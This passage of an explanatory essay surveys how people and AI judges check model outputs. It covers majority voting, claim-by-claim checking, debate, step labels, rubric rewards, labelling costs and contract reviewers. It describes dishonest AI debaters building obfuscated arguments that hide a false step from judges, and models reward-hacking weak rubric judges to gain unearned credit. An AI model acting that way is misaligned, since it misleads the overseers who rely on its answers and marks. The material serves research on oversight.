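There is less direct evidence about people. *Minority Reports* (2025), a study of workers who label images, found that ambiguous images made workers more likely to disagree with the majority, so their mistakes were not spread evenly. But the study treated the majority's answer as correct, so it could not detect images that misled most workers.

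### A million steps without a mistake

Voting can work extremely well when mistakes are mostly independent. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) had a language model solve the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves.

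They made each move a separate task. The model received the positions of the disks, the previous move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and returned the next move and the new positions. Instead of collecting a fixed number of votes, the system kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, then:

chance that the right answer wins = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

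This rule uses votes efficiently because it adds extra ones only where reviewers disagree. For the bus report, if reviewers are right 90% of the time and make mistakes independently, requiring a lead of three would take an average of 3.7 votes per claim and get all 20 claims right 97% of the time. A fixed panel of five would use more votes and get all 20 right only 84% of the time.

Suppose the model makes one mistake in every 1,000 moves. Without voting, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes gives it a 35% chance, and a lead of three gives it 99.9%. The lead needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues chose a lead of three, and GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, completed the puzzle without a wrong move.

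The team also tried to reduce shared mistakes. The system discarded any answer that was unusually long or in the wrong format, because both were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. In an earlier trial, the team ran the model twice on 10,000 moves, and it got no move wrong both times. A few moves in the full run were still much harder than the rest, including one that took 18 rounds of voting.

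The puzzle suited this method because the researchers could supply a strategy that divided it into steps, every move had one correct answer, and a program could tell whether two answers matched. There is no known, complete list of steps for deciding whether a council should buy electric buses. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan, which they tested, from having the insight to make one. In early experiments, they also had models propose and vote on ways to split up a problem, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into such small, simple steps.

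### What no vote on the parts can catch

Judging every claim in the bus report correctly can't reveal a fact that the report omits, such as the grant closing before the buses could arrive.

Two claims that are each true can also be false when combined. Suppose one gives the price of the basic bus and another gives the range of a more expensive version. Each matches the manufacturer's website, but the council can't buy a bus with that price and that range. *CLATTER* (2025), a paper on detecting false statements by language models, has a similar example about two people called Ann Jansson, a former footballer and an athletics medallist. A sentence that treats them as one person splits into two facts, each supported by the source. To catch such mistakes, the researchers had their model check whether the facts still held when they referred to the same person.

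Finally, the recommendation may not follow from the report's claims, even if each claim is true. The report could correctly state that electric buses cost less to run and then recommend them without addressing whether the savings cover the higher price. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, makes the more general point that readers may infer more from a set of true statements than the statements support. Splitting a text into claims can lose what the text implies, even if every statement is kept.

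A developer can add questions about how the parts fit together, but reviewers may get those wrong too. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes tests of four model judges on claims with both supporting and contradicting evidence. The judges were allowed to answer that the evidence conflicted, but they often chose one side. Making them sort the evidence first corrected at best about half of these one-sided verdicts (24 of 44 for one judge and 14 of 32 for another). The judges could often identify the conflict and still choose one side.

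Mistakes on the parts can also cancel the benefit of splitting. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting real-world claims into sub-claims improved the final verdicts when each sub-claim had its own evidence and a reliable label. When the labels were unreliable and the evidence was less specific, splitting sometimes made no difference or made the verdicts worse.

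### Judging arguments one step at a time

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, by the research organisation Ought (2020), tested whether a group of people could judge an argument when each of them saw only one step. The arguments were about film reviews by Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then made the best case for the claim, with several subclaims and quotations to support each one. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

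Some judges saw one subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and an argument had 4.2 steps on average. Ought used a "weakest link" rule, which counted a claim as true only if every step passed.

The main analysis covered 49 claims, of which 24 were true and 25 false. People who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the argument split into steps, the most favourable settings gave the right verdict on 34 claims, or 69%. Only one false claim was accepted, but 14 of the 24 true ones were rejected. A strict rule would be expected to produce this pattern, since one doubtful step is enough for it to reject a good argument.

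However, Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. Under them, the most sceptical judge effectively decided each step, and the step was rejected if that judge gave it less than a 23% chance of being correct. Under a less extreme rule, accuracy fell to 59%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. The judges disagreed widely, so the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their answers. A simpler version, in which judges saw the main claim with quotations and no subclaims, was right 65% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show that more splitting helped.

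Under the less extreme rule, the group accepted nine false claims, and in eight of these cases judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that Ebert was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese communism and Ebert's excitement that it was spreading. Together they seemed to support the claim, but Ebert was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert could respond only with quotations, which could not show that evidence was missing.

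In another case, the judges had to decide whether a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats" as a comment on immature adults. Facts elsewhere in the review made this clear, but they were too scattered to fit into a short quotation.

Ought's own staff wrote the claims and arguments, and chose claims that suited short arguments, so performance could easily be worse on longer or less convenient arguments. Ought hoped that larger trees and clearer instructions would improve performance.

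### Summaries of whole books

Ought's arguments had only two levels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to summarise novels using a process that sometimes had four or more levels. GPT-3 could take in only about 1,500 words at once, so a program cut each book into around 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the whole book.

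People wrote example summaries and compared the model's attempts at individual steps. Each of these tasks was larger than checking one claim, but none required reading a whole book. Reading a book and writing a summary took more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

For the final test, the team chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which GPT-3 had not seen in training. Two people read each book and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and more than 15% scored 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too. But on average the model's summaries were much worse than the human ones, and the full-book ratings were significantly lower than those for any of the smaller tasks. The model's summaries often read like lists of events instead of coherent accounts of the story.

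Mistakes built up partly because reviewers judged each summary only against the text the model had been given for that step, which above the lowest level consisted of other summaries. A reviewer could therefore approve an accurate summary of an inaccurate one. Reviewers also agreed with each other less when the earlier summaries were confusing. Wu and colleagues suggest that letting reviewers consult the original book might have reduced the problem.

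Other mistakes came from missing context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance, but the model was given only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Summaries could also leave out important themes. If a writer shows growing resentment through small details in many chapters, each detail may be too minor for its chapter's summary, so the final summary will omit the resentment. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* also left out that he had been president.

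More training on the higher levels did not solve this. A model trained only on the first group of passages and their combined summary did about as well on full books as one trained on every level, and Wu and colleagues could not fully explain why.

Newer models can read an entire book at once, so they don't have to lose context this way, but a reviewer who sees only one passage still lacks it. Splitting was also useful because someone who noticed a mistake in the final summary could often trace it back through the levels to the passage it came from.

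### Flaws that nobody can find

Some arguments are too long for a person to check every step. In a method called debate, two AI systems argue about an answer and point a judge to the steps that matter. For example, one might recommend electric buses, and the other might object that the running costs are wrong. They would then narrow the dispute to maintenance, then to batteries, and finally to one price that the judge can look up. The judge has to check only that price, provided the honest system can find the flaw.

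In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that this can fail. They had people debate physics problems in front of human judges. Early on, dishonest debaters sometimes made a series of true claims that were misleading as a whole. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question about which answer the claims supported, so that the honest debater could challenge the inference. They found no such fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which step is wrong.

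Suppose a debater wants to defend a false conclusion, that the electric buses will be cheaper over their lifetime. The debater picks a relevant statement that has about a 50% chance of being true, such as that battery prices will halve within five years, and makes two claims:

1. Battery prices will halve within five years.
2. If battery prices halve within five years, the electric buses will be cheaper.

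Since the conclusion is false, one of these claims must be false. The first is false if prices don't halve, and the second is false if they do. Nobody knows whether prices will halve, so nobody can tell which claim to challenge. The debater can then split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims, and exactly one is false. A judge who checks 20 of them at random has about a 2% chance of finding it.

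In a cleaner example from mathematics, a computer can quickly prove that a very large number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no factors below some value, and none above it. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which could take more computing power than anyone has.

A judge who refused to trust any long argument would also reject some honest ones, which can be just as long and depend on just as many steps. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest physics arguments, and each had reached about 30 steps when it was less than half complete. The judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to decide in the honest debater's favour, which Barnes and Christiano considered unrealistic.

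They believed they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics problem they had studied. They published examples but not how often such arguments fooled judges, so the experiments show that the problem can arise but not how common it is. They thought the problem probably limited iterated amplification too, because a person who combines a model's answers to sub-questions has no better way than a judge to find the false answer.

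### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, defends an answer, and another, the estimator, says how much to trust each part of the argument. A debate works as follows:

1. The prover gives an answer and splits the argument for it into a few subclaims.
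2. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true.
3. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover splits that subclaim, and the process repeats for a fixed number of rounds.
5. A person judges the last claim directly.

The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors, and loses the same amount if it is wrong. The estimator's rewards are the reverse. Rewards grow each round, so that an honest prover who exposes an error late in the debate more than makes up for earlier losses.

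Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but not which one. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover cannot tell where that estimate is wrong, so it gains almost nothing by hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can produce probabilities that work this way on average against any dishonest prover.

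The proof that an honest prover wins needs two assumptions. The prover must be able to correctly answer every subclaim that might come up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most s × e, where s measures how sensitive the argument is to these errors.

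For example, if two-thirds of studies support a drug and the conclusion is that most studies do, s is 4. A 1% chance of error in each study then creates at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong. But if a recommendation to buy buses depends on 20 claims all being true, s is 20, and the same 1% could add up to 20%. Higher sensitivity also slows training, because the number of debates needed before the system learns much grows roughly as s^d, where d is the number of rounds. For five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates when s is 4 and 3.2 million when s is 20.

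The method rejects unstable arguments, whether or not they are correct. This protects against dishonest provers, but it also rules out some correct arguments, including many mathematical proofs, which fail if any step is wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and this kind of debate for less precise ones. The writer of the bus report could make its argument more stable by giving several independent reasons for the recommendation, so that a mistake in one would not undermine the conclusion.

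The result is purely theoretical. The first version's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which three new co-authors found and corrected for the July 2026 revision. The proof treats the person's final judgement as correct by definition. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Someone would have to measure both rates for each use.

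Recent evidence from human judges comes from simpler kinds of debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), people's accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028), but they were still wrong about 42% of the time. Their accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, though that difference could easily have been due to chance.

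## Whether finer judgements train better models

If a reviewer marks claims 7 and 12 of the bus report as false, the developer can penalise the model for those two sentences. A preference for another report would not show which sentences to penalise. Working out which parts of an output are at fault is called the credit assignment problem, and the main reason to expect finer judgements to train better models is that they make this problem easier.

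How much finer judgements help depends on the alternative. In mathematics, a program can check the final answer with almost no human effort. For a report on buses, the usual alternative is a preference comparison, which takes a person's time just as finer judgements do.

### Step labels in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained models on primary-school word problems and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model gets wrong. Reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains a wrong step. For example, one model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" but reached the right answer.

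The team first compared a model that learned only from final answers with one that imitated full solutions written by people. The first model got 23.5% of final answers wrong and the second got 22.3% wrong, a small difference given that a written solution contains hundreds of times as much text as an answer. Their reasoning error rates differed more, at 19.8% and 11.4%, so the written solutions mainly helped the model reach correct answers through correct reasoning.

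The team then trained two reward models. For one, people marked the first major mistake in each solution, which gave 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions after the team discarded about a fifth of the data. For the other, a program checked the final answers of 96 solutions to each problem. When the team used each reward model to choose among 96 new solutions, the one trained on step labels gave slightly lower final-answer error (14.1% against 14.8%) and reasoning error (3.5% against 4.4%). When the team also used the reward models for reinforcement learning, the one trained on step labels gave slightly higher final-answer error (12.9% against 12.7%). The differences in reasoning error are too small to interpret, because they come from only 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed.

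The human step labels added so little because the reward model trained on final-answer labels had learned to check steps without them. Its verdicts matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a wrong step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that reward models may not learn to check steps this way outside mathematics. In mathematics a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, but a bus report can easily contain a false price and still make the right recommendation.

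Lightman and colleagues collected 800,000 step labels, about 80 times as many as the previous study, and used harder problems. Their reward model picked one solution from as many as 1,860 per problem, and its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. A reward model trained on final answers did clearly worse, and only slightly better than taking the most common answer, even though it had learned from at least ten times as many solutions. On more than 200 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model chose correctly 72.9% of the time and the answer-trained model 63.8%.

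The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so the team also ran a fairer test. They used the large step-trained model in place of human reviewers and had it label the same solutions in different ways to train smaller reward models. Step labels produced better reward models at every dataset size. The team also found that labels were about 2.6 times as useful when they came from wrong solutions that the current reward model rated highly as when they came from random solutions.

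Lightman and colleagues think the two studies are compatible, because in their own data a few step labels performed about as well as many final-answer labels. Step labels did better only in large numbers, which take a lot of labour to collect. The team collected nearly 1.09 million before removing quality checks and unfinished work, which would have taken about 3,000 hours at ten seconds per label.

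### Separate rules and marked passages

Two other early projects applied finer judgements to ordinary text. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. The team wrote 23 rules for it, such as not offering financial advice. A person received one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and judged whether it had. The team trained one reward model on these judgements and another on preference comparisons, and used both in reinforcement learning.

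To test whether separate rules helped, Glaese and colleagues had two people rate each of 538 conversations against every rule. A classifier that considered each rule separately scored 0.85 at detecting whether a conversation broke any rule, while one that learned only "safe" or "unsafe" scored 0.77. The score is the chance that the classifier rates a random rule-breaking conversation as worse than a random acceptable one. With half the training data, the rule-by-rule classifier scored 0.81 and the other scored 0.69. Rating every conversation on every rule is expensive, but they did so only for this test. Normally each person judged just the rule they had tried to break.

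A model trained only on preferences became more popular with raters but broke more rules. Adding the rule judgements and more conversations in which someone tried to provoke the model reduced violations, and the final version broke the chosen rule in 8% of such conversations. It did not improve on some rules, including those against stereotypes and medical advice. People looking for harm in general found kinds that no rule covered in at least 19 of 566 conversations.

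Wu, Hu and colleagues made the most direct comparison with RLHF in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023). Their model answered factual questions using supplied passages. Workers marked irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information in a single answer to each question. For the comparison, the same group of workers judged all six pairings of four answers. Both tasks took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65, or $16.50 an hour. Writing a good answer from scratch took about 15 minutes.

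The team trained a separate reward model for each type of error, using about 2,800 questions, and compared the result with ordinary RLHF on the same number of questions. People judged the fine-grained method's answers more complete in 19.5% of 200 comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties in the rest. They also found fewer false and irrelevant statements in its answers. But when they judged overall quality, the fine-grained method won 30.5% of comparisons and lost 24.5% (61 to 49), a gap that could easily be due to chance.

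The RLHF baseline was also weak. Its reward model predicted people's preferences only 57.2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and it was trained on far fewer questions than the 33,000 prompts used for InstructGPT's reward model. More comparisons might have closed the gap. A smaller experiment on toxic language avoids this problem because both versions used the same automatic toxicity detector. Scoring the text after every sentence reduced measured toxicity from 0.192 to 0.081, while scoring it once at the end reduced it to 0.130. The finer reward helped here even though the judgements were no better, but the same detector was also used to measure the final results.

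Wu and colleagues then removed one reward model at a time. Without the one for irrelevance, answers became 76% longer and the trained model copied large parts of the passages, because nothing in the reward discouraged this.

### Checkable answers and automatic labels

By 2025, developers had found a cheaper way to train models on mathematics and code. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In the main reasoning stages, the model wrote several answers to each problem, a program checked them, and training made the better-scoring answers more likely. The resulting model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

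DeepSeek had tried step-level reward models early in the project and dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, lists the reasons:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one step.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model trained against a step-level reward model learns to exploit its mistakes, so the developer has to keep retraining the reward model.

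The last objection also applies to other learned reward models. Lightman and colleagues did not train a model against their reward model, so their results don't answer it. *VeriGate* (2026) makes the same criticism of using step-level reward models as the main source of reward. DeepSeek's experience is strong evidence that a developer can train a very capable reasoning model without step labels, but weak evidence that step labels cannot help, because DeepSeek reported a failed attempt rather than a controlled comparison. But DeepSeek still used preference-trained reward models for helpfulness and safety in the final stage of training.

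Developers who still wanted step labels looked for ways to get them without paying people. In one method, a model finishes a solution many times from a given step, and the share of attempts that reach the right answer becomes the label for that step. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) traces this method to a system called Math-Shepherd. The labels can be wrong, because a model may recover from a bad step or make a mistake after a good one.

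*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared reward models trained on automatic labels from repeated attempts, labels from a model judge, and human labels. It tested whether each could find the first mistake in a solution. Human labels worked best, although there were only 264,000 of them, compared with 860,000 from the model judge. The automatic labels did worst, despite being the largest set. The reward model trained on the judge's labels accepted at least 94% of correct solutions but located the first mistake in only 22% to 44% of flawed ones, depending on problem difficulty.

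Human labels lost their advantage when the reward models instead chose the best of several solutions. The chosen solutions were right 64.9% of the time on average with human labels and 65.3% with the model judge's. The datasets contained different solutions, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who labelled them. Still, it suggests that human step labels are more useful to a developer who needs to locate mistakes than to one who only wants more right answers.

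Even this advantage may shrink. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model trained to check solutions and rewarded only for correctly predicting whether the final answer was right. The model also became better at judging individual steps, much as DeepMind's reward model trained on final answers had in 2022.

### Criteria where no program can check the answer

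Gunjal and colleagues introduced a rubric method in which a model writes criteria from a question and a reference answer, including "pitfall" criteria for common mistakes. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining rubrics with checkable answers trained better models than using either alone.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that training a small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubric scores raised its average across seven benchmarks from 39.2 to 45.6. Training it to imitate example answers raised the average to 45.0. A model twice the size averaged 50.4 with rubric scores and 49.9 with imitation. On these averages, a developer with good example answers could have got nearly all the benefit without reinforcement learning.

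In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better research plans and checked the results with human experts. Testing such plans by carrying them out is slow and expensive. Instead, a language model read 6,872 published machine learning papers, and for each one wrote a research goal and ten criteria for a good plan. A frozen copy of the original model then marked the new model's plans against these criteria. It counted a criterion as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and having no overlooked flaws. Plans over 750 words lost marks, because in early versions the plans had become much longer during training.

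No person labelled any of the training data. For the final test, 25 experts compared plans from the trained and untrained models for 100 goals. Three experts judged each goal and spent 45 minutes on each comparison, or 225 hours in total. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and gave its plans an average score of 7.89 out of ten, compared with 7.31 for the untrained model's. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for two. But the trained model's plans were more complicated as well as more thorough, and the experts preferred them only 43.7% of the time on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility.

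The experts marked the criteria much less strictly than the model judges were told to. They usually accepted a criterion if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly, and passed 79.8% of criteria for the trained model and 73.8% for the untrained one. A model judge that applied the seven guidelines to a different set of plans passed only 24.1%, even though those plans summarised what the published papers had done. When three model judges marked the same plans as the experts, their majority verdict agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus (kappa = 0.297). The judges were too noisy to trust on a single plan, but training on their marks still improved the plans in the experts' view.

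As training went on, the model's self-awarded marks kept rising, but after about 120 steps a stronger judge no longer found the same improvement. The later plans contained unnecessary detail that may have led the weaker judge to mark them too highly. Goel and colleagues used the version from step 100, which their experts compared only with the untrained model. The study therefore shows that rubric training worked, but not whether it worked better than preference comparisons would have.

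### Meeting the criteria without improving

Researchers call this behaviour reward hacking, and several 2026 studies examine it in rubric training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates hacking caused by a judge that wrongly marks criteria as met from hacking caused by a rubric that leaves things out.

To measure the judge's mistakes, they trained models on medical and scientific questions and regularly showed the answers to a panel of three stronger judges. At each check, they looked at the criteria that the training judge had just started to mark as met:

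exploitation rate = weight of newly met criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly met criteria

With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, this rate rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. With a stronger judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met half of a two-part criterion, assumed things the answer didn't state, or gave credit for being on the right topic. For example, if a criterion asked for the size of the bus grant and its closing date, either judge might accept an answer that gave only the size.

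Using a stronger judge didn't make up for incomplete rubrics. After medical training with the stronger judge, a panel of three AI models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared answers without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% rewarded them for being correct or leaving something out. Answers grew longer and contained more false claims. Human readers might have judged the trade-off differently, and the team trained each version only once.

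*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal and attributed it to how developers add up the marks. Rubric training raised Qwen3-4B's score on health questions from 26.6 to 32.1, measured by criteria like those it had trained on. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that were written by physicians and not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral was clear. In one answer, the advice to call an ambulance did not appear until more than 2,000 characters in.

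The team edited 300 answers before any training and could already see the problem. Adding the name of a relevant item without analysis raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. A model can therefore get a higher reward by mentioning many easy things than by getting the hard decision right.

Their remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them. Under the earlier rubric for the bus report, a report that gave the right purchase price (weight 1.0) and named the grant (0.3), but did not compare lifetime costs (0.7), scored 0.65. If price and lifetime costs form one group, the same report scores only 0.3 / 2.0, or 0.15. The grouping also changes what the model gains by learning to meet one criterion reliably when it never met it before:

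gain = (weight of the group / total weight) × chance of meeting the rest of the group

Under simple addition, getting the purchase price right is worth 0.50 whatever else the report contains. When the judgements are grouped, it is worth 0.17 if the model compares lifetime costs 20% of the time, and 0.77 if it does so 90% of the time. The model therefore no longer gets much credit for one easy part of a question it otherwise fails.

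Grouping the same medical criteria, without rewording them, recovered about a third of the loss. The full method, which also cancels a group's credit when an answer fails seriously, such as by delaying urgent care, scored 36.8. That is better than 26.0 but well below the untrained model's 54.1, although the untrained model met fewer of the other criteria. A model, not clinicians, marked all of these answers.

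Rubric training backfires in some fields but not in others. When two model judges compared answers without a rubric, both almost always preferred the trained model's creative writing. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of comparisons and the other in 94%. In science, the judges disagreed, with one nearly always choosing the trained model and the other choosing the untrained one 90% of the time.

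Other proposed remedies change the rubric itself. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's mistakes. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at every step, so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. *MetaRubric* and *Rubric Dropout* measure success with stronger model judges, which could miss some of the same errors that the weaker judge misses.

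### What the labels would cost

Wu and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback at the same labelling cost, but none of these studies compared preferences, step labels and rubrics on one task and budget. A rough calculation for the bus report shows what drives the difference. Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 1,000 requests from councils, each needing a report with 20 checkable claims and a recommendation. Only the first figure below comes from a study, and the rest are assumptions:

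- Reviewers earn $16.50 an hour, the rate that Wu and colleagues paid, with no vendor's fee and no discarded work.
- A reviewer takes 12 minutes to read a report and two minutes to check a claim.
- A transport planner earns $60 an hour, and takes an hour to write a 20-item rubric or ten minutes to correct one that a model has drafted.
- During training, the model writes 40 reports for each request, and a model judge marks each report for five cents.
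- Reviewers audit 1,000 of the judge's verdicts, at two minutes each.

| Method | Human time per request | Cost for 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Preference comparison, one reviewer | 24 minutes | $6,600 |
| Preference comparison, three reviewers | 72 minutes | $19,800 |
| A label for each claim and the recommendation, one reviewer | 52 minutes | $14,300 |
| A label for each claim and the recommendation, three reviewers | 156 minutes | $42,900 |
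| A new rubric for each request, written by the planner | 60 minutes, plus the audit | $62,550 |
| A new rubric for each request, drafted by a model | 10 minutes, plus the audit | $12,550 |
| One rubric for all requests | Almost none, plus the audit | $2,610 |

Claim labels, the report's equivalent of step labels, cost about twice as much as comparisons here but provide 21 verdicts instead of one. The difference in cost depends heavily on how long each claim takes to check. At 36 seconds per claim, the two methods would cost the same.

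Stopping at the first mistake, as Lightman's reviewers did, would also save money. If two of the 20 claims are false and in random positions, a reviewer would check seven claims on average before stopping, reducing the cost per reviewer to about $7,150. This loses little information in a mathematical solution, where later steps usually build on the mistake, but in the bus report the developer would never learn about the second false claim.

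A single shared rubric is by far the cheapest option, but it is also easy to game, because training rewards the same 20 criteria throughout. The judge would give 800,000 verdicts, and people would check 1,000 of them. Even a perfect audit would show only whether the judge had applied the criteria correctly. To find out whether the criteria had left out something important, the developer could pay reviewers to compare 200 pairs of reports from the trained and untrained models, without showing them the rubric. This would take 80 hours and cost $1,320, bringing the total to $3,930. If the reviewers mostly preferred the untrained model, the developer would know that the rising scores were misleading.

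## How contract reviewing works and where it fails

The cost calculations for the bus report assume that reviewers read carefully, know enough to judge and answer honestly. Developers have limited control over this, because data vendors recruit the reviewers and sometimes pass the work on to other companies. GlobalLogic, for example, supplies people who rate Google's AI products. It employs some of these raters itself and gets others through at least seven staffing firms, according to *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity.

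The workforce includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees, according to Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report from the news agency AFP, lists pay of $30 to $50 an hour for specialists on Outlier, a platform owned by the data vendor Scale AI, and about one cent per task on Remotasks, another Scale platform, for work that can take hours. Scale told AFP that its hourly rates meet or exceed local minimum wages, which is hard to reconcile with the Remotasks rate.

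### Inside OpenAI's review projects

Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, describes how hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations in order to improve the chatbot's responses. Cox, a reporter at the news site 404 Media, saw instruction guides, internal message channels, the rating system and some of the conversations, and interviewed a person who works with them. Each task has three stages:

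1. The contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. The contractor summarises what they think the user wants.
3. The contractor rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's responses.

In one guide, an excellent response shows an understanding of the user's intent, gives accurate help, and is clear, natural and suitably warm. The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT to flatter and agree with users less readily, and not to present itself as if it were a person.

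Eight days later, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) described another layer, in which contractors review other contractors' work. The article draws on other internal documents and on interviews with three contractors from various OpenAI projects. According to one document, a project can include more than 10,000 contractors.

This is layered human review of whole responses. It is closer to the menu company that Haas and colleagues studied, where experienced workers checked other people's work, than to a system that sends each claim to three people. If Project Lily covered the bus report, a contractor would read the council's request, note that it wants to know whether to replace its diesel buses, and then rate several complete reports. They might look up the price in claim 7, but no one would be specifically assigned to do so.

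Parts of the work resemble micro-judgements. Deciding whether a response flatters the user is like marking one criterion in a rubric. Whether a colleague used AI is also a narrow question, and a reviewer can answer it without deciding which response was best. The written summary separates understanding the request from judging the answers, so if two contractors give very different ratings, their summaries could show whether they read the request differently. But the same person completes all three stages, so someone who misunderstands the request will probably misjudge every response to it.

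### Secret use of AI

All three contractors told Cox that reviewers must not use AI, and two said people had lost their jobs for doing so. One said it happened "all the time" and was the fastest way to get removed. Another admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as their termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

Two of the contractors worked for Mercor, a data vendor. Mercor told 404 Media that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule. This supports the contractors' claim that there is a ban and that people lose work for breaking it, but it doesn't show how many people use AI or how many of them Mercor catches.

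An internal document sets the rules for catching contractors who use AI. Contractors who review others' work may not use AI detection tools such as GPTZero, because the tools are unreliable. They also may not use AI themselves, even to translate or correct their grammar. Instead, they look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI (such as too many dashes) and work finished very quickly. They must judge the overall pattern and not explain their suspicions, since an explanation would make AI use easier to hide. Withholding the explanation also makes it harder for innocent contractors to defend themselves.

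Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, provide some evidence on how well such cues work. In July and August 2025, they gave 250 people in the United States a survey about drones and privacy, and recorded what they typed, copied and pasted. They suspected a participant of using AI in any of three cases:

- The participant copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.
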